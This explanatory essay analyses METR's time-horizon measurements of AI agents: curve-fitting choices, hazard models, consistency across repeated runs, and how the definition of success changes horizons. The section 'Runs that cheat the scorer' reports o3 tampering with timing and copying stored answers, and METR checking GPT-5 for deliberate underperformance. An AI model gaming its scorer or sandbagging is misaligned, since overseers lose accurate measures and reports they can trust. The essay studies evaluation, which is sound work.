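Until 3 March 2026, METR's own method also made the curves too shallow. Its software used regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values so that a statistical model does not follow chance patterns too closely. The penalty was the square of the slope, which pulled the slopes towards zero, although METR had no good reason to favour shallow curves.

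The mistake made 50% horizons too long for strong agents and too short for weak ones. A strong agent succeeds on most of the suite, and a flatter curve can match that success rate only if it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The reverse holds for weak agents, which fail most of the suite. The mistake generally lowered 80% horizons for all agents.

The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It lowered METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, but raised the model's 80% horizon from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The first estimate was online for less than two weeks, but anyone comparing horizons from early 2026 needs to know which version each figure comes from.

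### Other reasonable curves

After the correction, Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the same results. Some keep the logistic curve but make it less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One of these caps the success rate at 99.5%, since research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Others use an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% more slowly, or a survival curve that treats failure like a death. Still others assume no formula and average the success rates of tasks of similar length.

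For recent models, these alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 is the most affected. The alternatives mostly bring the two horizons closer together, because a curve that allows for some failures on easy tasks can be steeper elsewhere. Most of the results still lie inside METR's very wide confidence intervals. The curves also give more similar estimates once Barry corrects for errors in the human times. His 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 then range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, and his 80% horizons from 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes.

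Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking its predictions against the agent's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best. He arrived at it by testing whether regularisation would help if it pulled each agent's slope towards the average instead of towards zero. The predictions kept improving as he made the pull stronger, and the strongest possible pull gives every agent the same slope.

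A shared slope probably works better because METR has too little data to measure each agent's slope accurately. A few odd results can tilt one agent's curve, but a shared slope largely averages out errors across agents. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed in October 2026 that a shared slope works better. It beat METR's usual method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy, so they used it as the baseline for their own models.

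If all agents share one slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for each of them, about 5.2 by Barry's figures. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. If this is the best model of the data, the 80% horizon adds almost nothing to the 50% horizon when comparing agents.

Several other curves, including METR's usual one, predicted the missing results almost as well, so the data give only weak grounds for choosing between them. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, because using different tasks often doubles or halves a horizon.

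### The measured record

The table lists METR's estimates for some of the best-known models. It includes 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them for both thresholds or where the interval is especially wide. The "enlarged" suite dates from January 2026.

| Model and release date | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Original | 2 seconds | Under 1 second | – |
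| GPT-3, May 2020 | Original | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Original | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Original | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Enlarged | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Enlarged | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | 8 |
| o3, April 2025 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min (1 to 4.5 h) | 25 minutes (8 to 65 min) | 5.5 |
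| GPT-5, August 2025 | Enlarged | 3 h 34 min | 32 minutes | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Enlarged, before correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Enlarged, corrected | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) | 1 h 10 min | 10 |

When METR enlarged its task suite, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, so the record has to combine both suites. Some of the other models were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old confidence intervals. METR also skips some important releases, and in May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

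From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, an average of roughly once every six months. It has grown faster recently. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023 was 131 days.

A doubling every seven months makes horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 each year. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January figures, puts the new pace at a factor of ten a year. METR had noted the possible acceleration in its original paper, but the evidence then came from only six models.

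The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues has a reported doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. Newsroom America reports that progress on automatically checkable work is still exponential, but the 3.6-month doubling time does not apply to the update's judgment-heavy tasks.

Forecasters have struggled to anticipate the faster pace. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. The longer trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative.

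### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

Estimating a 50% horizon requires both tasks that the agent usually fails and tasks it usually completes. By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models usually failed. On 8 May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Under the formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should still succeed 41% of the time on a 30-hour task, and the enlarged suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Almost all the evidence about such an agent therefore comes from tasks it is more likely than not to complete. METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, so small changes in the slope change the horizon a lot.

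The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, a little under half of the estimate, to 66 hours, five and a half times the estimate. The results are good evidence that the model's horizon is more than a few hours, but they don't rule out a horizon of more than a working week, because the suite has no tasks that long for the model to fail.

The longer tasks in the November update extend the range that METR can measure, although their estimated lengths add uncertainty of their own.

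### Can the data identify the growth path?

Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 LessWrong post that METR's data can't distinguish between different growth trajectories and that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Several analyses bear on these claims, although they were not written as replies to him.

METR holds that an exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and estimates of the ceiling would vary greatly with small changes in the data.

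This comparison ended before most of the recent acceleration. Doubling times of 210, 185 and 135 days could mean that growth is continually speeding up, or that it switched once to a faster exponential. *METR Time Horizons* favours a third explanation, that the fast pace comes from growing spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, but doesn't settle which of the other two explanations is right.

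The measurements are too imprecise to separate these paths over a short period. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, which is 13 months of progress even at the fastest reported rate. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share many errors. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time stable for a similar reason, but that analysis tested errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, not the shape of future growth.

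Moss's first claim therefore holds up well in forecasting, where it matters most. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is just under four doublings from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. At the historical rate of one doubling every seven months, the best models would reach it in spring 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in spring 2027, or sooner if growth keeps accelerating.

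The evidence for Barry's second claim is much weaker, at least for Opus 4.6. METR puts the model's 80% horizon at 70 minutes, so an error of a factor of ten would make the true figure either 7 minutes or nearly 12 hours. The higher figure is almost the same as the model's 50% horizon, which would leave no room for its success rate to decline gradually as tasks get longer. The lower figure is far below the result of a method that follows the local average without assuming a particular curve, which gives about 67 minutes. Barry's other reasonable curves at most double METR's figure.

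The 80% horizon can differ much more if "80%" is defined another way. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate, averaged over easy and hard tasks, is 80%. An alternative is the length at which the agent would succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty. Since agents pass some tasks every time and fail others of the same length every time, the curve for a typical task should be steeper than the average curve. If its slope were 2, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 6 hours for typical tasks, about five times the 71 minutes in the earlier example. An employer who doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard needs METR's 80% horizon.

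### Has the gap between 50% and 80% widened?

In absolute terms, the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has grown from a few seconds for GPT-3 to almost 11 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It would have grown even if the 80 percent horizon had grown as fast as the 50 percent horizon, because when both double, the difference between them doubles too.

The ratio is more informative, and in METR's published figures it jumps from around 5 for GPT-5 to 10 for Opus 4.6. Some of this jump comes from the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's ratio from 5.5 to 6.7. Opus 4.6 still stands out on the enlarged suite, where its ratio before the March correction was 14, compared with 6.7 for GPT-5. But the ratio had not been rising steadily before Opus 4.6, since Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a higher ratio than GPT-5.

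Commenters on the LessWrong post *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* disagreed about what it would mean if the 50% horizon rose while the 80% horizon stayed flat. One suggested that such models had improved by a similar amount at all task lengths. Another replied that the change was mainly in the slope of the curve. The formula supports the second commenter, since with a constant slope both horizons must grow by the same factor, so the 50% horizon can rise alone only if the curve becomes shallower.

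Unexpected successes on long tasks make the curve shallower and increase the ratio, just as unexpected failures on short tasks do. A commenter in the same discussion noted that some recent models outside OpenAI's GPT series succeed more often on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. A logistic curve can't fall and then rise, so the best fit to such results is a flatter curve. Opus 4.6 probably shows the same effect because of its high scores on METR's eight-hour machine-learning tasks.

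When Barry removed the failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the ratio of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon fell from 10 to about 4.5, lower than GPT-5's. This leaves little evidence that newer models in general are less dependable relative to their 50% horizons. A slope shared across models predicts results best, so dividing a model's 50% horizon from that fit by about five probably estimates its 80% horizon better than the model's own curve does.

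## Why success falls as tasks get longer

There are two main explanations for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. One is that an agent can make a mistake at any step, so more steps mean more chances to fail. The other is that a longer task is more likely to include something the agent can't do at all. Both can produce the same success curve, but they predict different results when the agent tries the same task again.

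### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It would need to get each step right about 99.3% of the time to complete the task half the time, and about 99.8% of the time to complete it 80% of the time.

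The same reasoning gives the number of steps, *n*, that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, its horizon is 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent could now do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. When accuracy is high, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the horizon.

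In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast growth in the length of tasks that models can do. They also tested whether models could follow a long procedure of easy steps. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the researchers gave the model a word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan anything or recall any facts.

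All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both could do a single step almost perfectly.

In another test, the researchers gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, which reasoned before answering, managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent and equally hard, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Both would be more than 99.9% accurate per step, but GPT-5 can do a task five times as long. Looking up and adding numbers is much simpler than an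 agent's usual work, so success on this test doesn't guarantee success on long real tasks.

The models' accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer record alone reduced their accuracy. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect they call "self-conditioning". Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, so errors in the record make further errors more likely.

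Very large models handled the longer record well but still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did no worse with errors in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning can therefore make mistakes accumulate faster than the formula predicts, but it is probably a weaker explanation for the failures of recent agents, because most of these agents use reasoning models.

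### An agent with a half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared an agent's failures to radioactive decay. Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, worked with the hazard rate instead. This is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. He measured the stretches in human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life:

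success rate = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord combined these ratios with METR's seven-month doubling time to estimate that, on tasks of a given length, agents would reach an 80% success rate about a year after they reached 50%, and 99% about four years after they reached 50%.

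Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.32 predicted by a constant hazard, given the noise in the data. Later ratios are mostly lower. METR's first figures for GPT-5 (August 2025) give 0.18, but they predate its correction of a fitting mistake that lowered 80% horizons. Its corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) give 0.10. With a constant hazard, that model's 80% horizon would be nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes.

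Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's results and found that the ratio depends heavily on the task suite. On the original suite, the slopes of about half the models imply a ratio above 0.25, and GPT-5's ratio is 0.29, not far from Ord's prediction. On the enlarged suite, the ratio is below 0.25 for 19 of 20 models. Ord's model was a reasonable description of the data he had, but it doesn't fit the later results.

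### A hazard that seems to fall

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which statisticians often use to study how machines wear out:

success rate = exp(−(*t* / *s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the scale in hours, and *k* determines how the hazard changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an ageing machine. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the further an agent gets, the less likely it is to fail in the next stretch.

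Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. The table shows the formula's results for these values.

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | Baseliners (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
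| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Most of the ratios on the enlarged suite are much closer to 0.15, the value for a typical agent, than to 0.32. A low *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and the agent on very short ones.

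*k* has changed little between older and newer models. Newer models fail less often at every stage of a task, but their success rate still falls with task length in much the same way. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to have a more human-like *k*, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon only average. But Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was similar to those for other agents, which Ord found puzzling and thought might be due to noise.

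METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the difference is too small to settle which is right. The choice of curve matters a lot at high success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic curve, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

### Correcting mistakes

People's success falls more slowly, possibly because they correct their mistakes. In METR's original data, human baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

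If steps are independent, repairing nine mistakes in ten lengthens an agent's horizon as much as making a tenth as many mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps if every mistake ruins the task. If it notices and repairs nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and the horizon grows to 693 steps.

In 2025, Ord took the roughly constant hazard as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their own answers did not completely remove the effect of earlier errors. Deleting the earlier answers helped, but an agent usually can't discard its past work, because it needs a record of what it has done.

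However, the human curve is not clear evidence of error correction. METR pooled the attempts of people with different abilities. Ord points out that even if each person had a constant hazard, the pooled success rate would fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, because the most able people would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. METR's pay scheme also encouraged baseliners to give up, which affects how their success rate changes with task length.

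### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A mix of tasks can make an agent's hazard appear to fall in the same way. If an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and half the tasks of every length are hard, its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 56% on two-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would infer a 28% chance of failure in the first hour and 22% in the second.

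Between four and eight hours, the average success rate drops only from 41% to 29%, as if the agent had an 8% chance of failing each hour, even though its hourly chance of failure hasn't changed on any task. The agent fails almost all the hard tasks of this length, so nearly all its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where that chance was low from the start.

Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proved that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks whose hazard rates are constant but differ from task to task, or from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. Since 19 of the 20 models on the enlarged suite meet this condition, Hamilton's low values of *k* don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

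In the extreme case, a task contains an obstacle that the agent can never overcome, such as a type of file it can't read. If every hour of human work has an even chance of containing such an obstacle, the agent's success rate halves with each extra hour. A one-hour half-life would produce the same curve, even though the agent here never makes a random mistake. Researchers would need to run each task more than once to distinguish these obstacles from random mistakes, because the obstacles would make the agent fail the same tasks every time.

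### What repeated attempts reveal

Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. The tasks with mixed results fit the explanation that mistakes accumulate, while those it always failed may contain something it can't do.

These thirds are approximate. As *How to game the METR plot* pointed out, the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so each third has at most five tasks. "Every time" also refers to a small number of attempts. METR now plans six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six about half the time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all of METR's models, 83% of sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, which supports the same conclusion.

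Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent has a chance *p* of succeeding on a particular task and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Researchers average over a benchmark's tasks to get a figure for the whole benchmark. The table compares three agents that all have a 50% success rate on a single attempt.

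| Chance of success on each task | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third certain, a third impossible, a third 50% | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Half certain, half impossible | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Four more attempts almost guarantee a success for the first agent and do nothing for the third. The middle row resembles GPT-5's results. Someone who knows only the 50% figure can't tell which row applies, and the difference matters to an employer considering retries or an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

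Other results from METR's data show that agents tend to repeat their successes. Zhao cites an October 2026 study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on four attempts out of four. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard, it would be about seven times shorter, given the slope Barry found when using a single slope for all agents.

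### Doing a task twice or doing a longer one

Zhao also used the repeated attempts to test whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard stays constant throughout each task, succeeding twice at the same one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

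A typical leading model was as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a task of about 79 minutes on the original suite, or 86 minutes on the enlarged one. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers an agent's chance of success more than requiring it to do the task twice. This difference was statistically clear for all five of the strongest models on the original suite, but not for any of the ten strongest when Zhao used only the enlarged suite's tasks with measured human times.

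Such a result could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. It could also mean that longer tasks are harder from the beginning. Zhao tested the second possibility with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, a model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

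For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, even though these added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Breaking up a long task may therefore help, but only if someone can check the intermediate result.

The experiment used two small models on arithmetic, so it doesn't establish that leading agents have the same problem with software tasks. It does show that extra length can make even the early steps harder. METR records only whether an agent succeeded at the end, and you usually can't tell from such data whether the early steps got harder or mistakes accumulated. To tell these apart, Zhao suggests building short and long tasks with the same opening steps and recording whether the agent is still on track at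 a fixed point.

### How consistent agents are from run to run

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

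They tried to make the runs as similar as possible. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. Small differences remained because, for example, rounding errors can depend on how busy the server is. The results might have been less consistent at the higher temperatures that some agents need to perform their best.

The researchers scored each task by how far the agent's success rate over the five attempts was from 50%:

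consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores how consistent an agent's results are over five attempts at the same task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An early version of the paper gave lower scores because a mistake in the formula reduced every task with mixed results to zero.

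Rabanser and colleagues consider this level of consistency low, and report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all the models. A score of 0.87 implies mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 implies mixed results on between 47% and 70%. But the scores are much higher than they would be if every task were equally hard. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 on average over five attempts. The tracker's agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.85, so most of its failures must have been on the same tasks each time.

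An agent can also be consistent by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded on only 16.7% of attempts but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than most of the others. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones because they failed the hard ones every time.

Agents have not reliably become more consistent as they have become more capable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one. Across runs, agents tended to take the same kinds of action but in a different order.

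Testing agents with identical instructions may also make them look more reliable than they are in ordinary use, where people word the same request differently. When the researchers reworded the GAIA questions without changing their meaning, several models became markedly less accurate.

A fixed set of impossible tasks would be less of a problem if agents could recognise them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task, then paired its successes with its failures. On the tracker, the agents were more confident about the success in 54% to 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

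## How the definition of success changes the horizon

METR builds its curve from runs marked as successes or failures, so it needs a criterion for success. For most of its tasks, a program scores the run by testing the agent's code or comparing its answer with a stored one. A colleague who had to use the work might judge the same run differently.

Even a slightly stricter judge can shorten a horizon a great deal. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. Suppose a reviewer rejects the same proportion of its test-passing runs at every task length.

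| Passing runs the reviewer turns down | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| One in ten | 8 h 16 min | 23 minutes |
| One in five | 5 h 7 min | None |
| Half | None | None |

If a reviewer rejects one in five passing runs, the agent's success rate can't exceed 80%, even on one-minute tasks. The success curve approaches 80% but never reaches it, so the agent has no 80% horizon, and its 50% horizon falls by more than half. Real reviewers probably aren't equally strict at every task length, but any fault that occurs on both short and long tasks will lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

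### Passing the tests and being usable

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, published in August 2025, METR judged the same work by automated tests and by human review. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the project developers' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR then reviewed the code by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without changes. The usual faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Fixing code that had passed the tests would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

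The agent's success rate was therefore either 38% or zero, and neither number records that it had often done most of the job.

Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and the reviewers were METR's own. A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also rejected some human-written repairs that their projects had accepted. After correcting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the passing AI repairs. If they rejected half at every task length, the agents would have no 50% horizon, as in the last row of the table.

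The agents may still have been capable of mergeable work. A human contributor can fix and resubmit code that a maintainer sends back, but METR's agents had no such chance. They may also not have known what the maintainers cared about. Tests can also fail a correct solution because it works differently from the one their author had in mind.

Some newer benchmarks use the stricter standard. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. A percentage on a fixed set of tasks doesn't by itself measure task length, but this score suggests that writing mergeable changes is no longer nearly impossible for AI, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

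### Messy tasks

A task that a program can score is usually tidy in other ways. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the "messiness" of their tasks with a list of 16 features that make real work harder. A task gets a point if, for example, a mistake is irreversible, the situation changes while the agent works, the agent has to find information it wasn't given, or it can't check its own result.

The longer tasks in the original suite averaged 3.2 points out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks than their length predicted, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that the trend was not confined to tidy work. But even the messier half of their tasks was tidy by office standards, so the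 results don't show how agents would do on a task that scored 12.

How benchmark designers choose tasks adds to the problem. METR (2026) acknowledges in its January list of limitations that, like most designers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. These are likely to be among the next tasks models master, but real work also includes many tasks that may take models much longer to master, and some of those are short. For example, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

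The list also includes SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where task length may not affect success at all. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The list's author still doesn't know why. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, a set of tasks has no meaningful horizon, however realistic the tasks are.

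### Runs that cheat the scorer

An agent can also trick a program that scores automatically. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and the model tampered with the timing so that the program only appeared faster. In other runs, the agent copied a stored answer it was not supposed to see. METR counts such runs as failures when it finds them.

Finding cases of cheating takes work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, mainly to check that the model was not deliberately underperforming. The review also detected many cases of cheating. It was possible only because METR had access to the reasoning, and a cheat that left no trace there would have counted as a success.

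A few undetected cheats can inflate an agent's measured horizon considerably. Suppose an agent appears to succeed on half of all 12-hour tasks, but 5 runs in every 100 were undetected cheats, so its honest success rate is 45%. With a slope of 0.6, its true 50% horizon is about 8 hours 35 minutes, nearly 30% shorter. It is also not always obvious what counts as cheating. If an agent is told to get the best score it can and exploits a fault in the test, it has, in a sense, followed its instructions. Whether the run counts as cheating then depends on how METR thinks a reasonable person would have understood those instructions.

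### How OpenAI scores its own researchers' tasks

AI companies can observe agents on real work without designing tasks, since their own staff give agents work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* published the first detailed figures on 6 September 2026. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to read the records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long they would have taken a person, since nobody timed a person doing them.

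OpenAI reported success rates only for tasks where the classifier could determine the outcome. This could make the rates too high or too low, because a researcher may give up on a session or use its result without leaving a clear sign of either.

Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once with a correction or an instruction. Counting only the tasks that agents completed unaided would cut the success rate for tasks of this length by more than half. METR's benchmark doesn't have this ambiguity because no one is present to intervene.

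In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition contains no success rate and allows for human help, a company can meet it with agents that usually fail at a day's work when left alone.

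OpenAI published a second post under the same main title on 18 November. It used a revised method and counted only tasks completed without intervention, so its figures are not comparable with September's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two bands, shown in the first two rows below. The other two rows are rough horizons calculated from those results with METR's formula, assuming that a typical task lies in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale.

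| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

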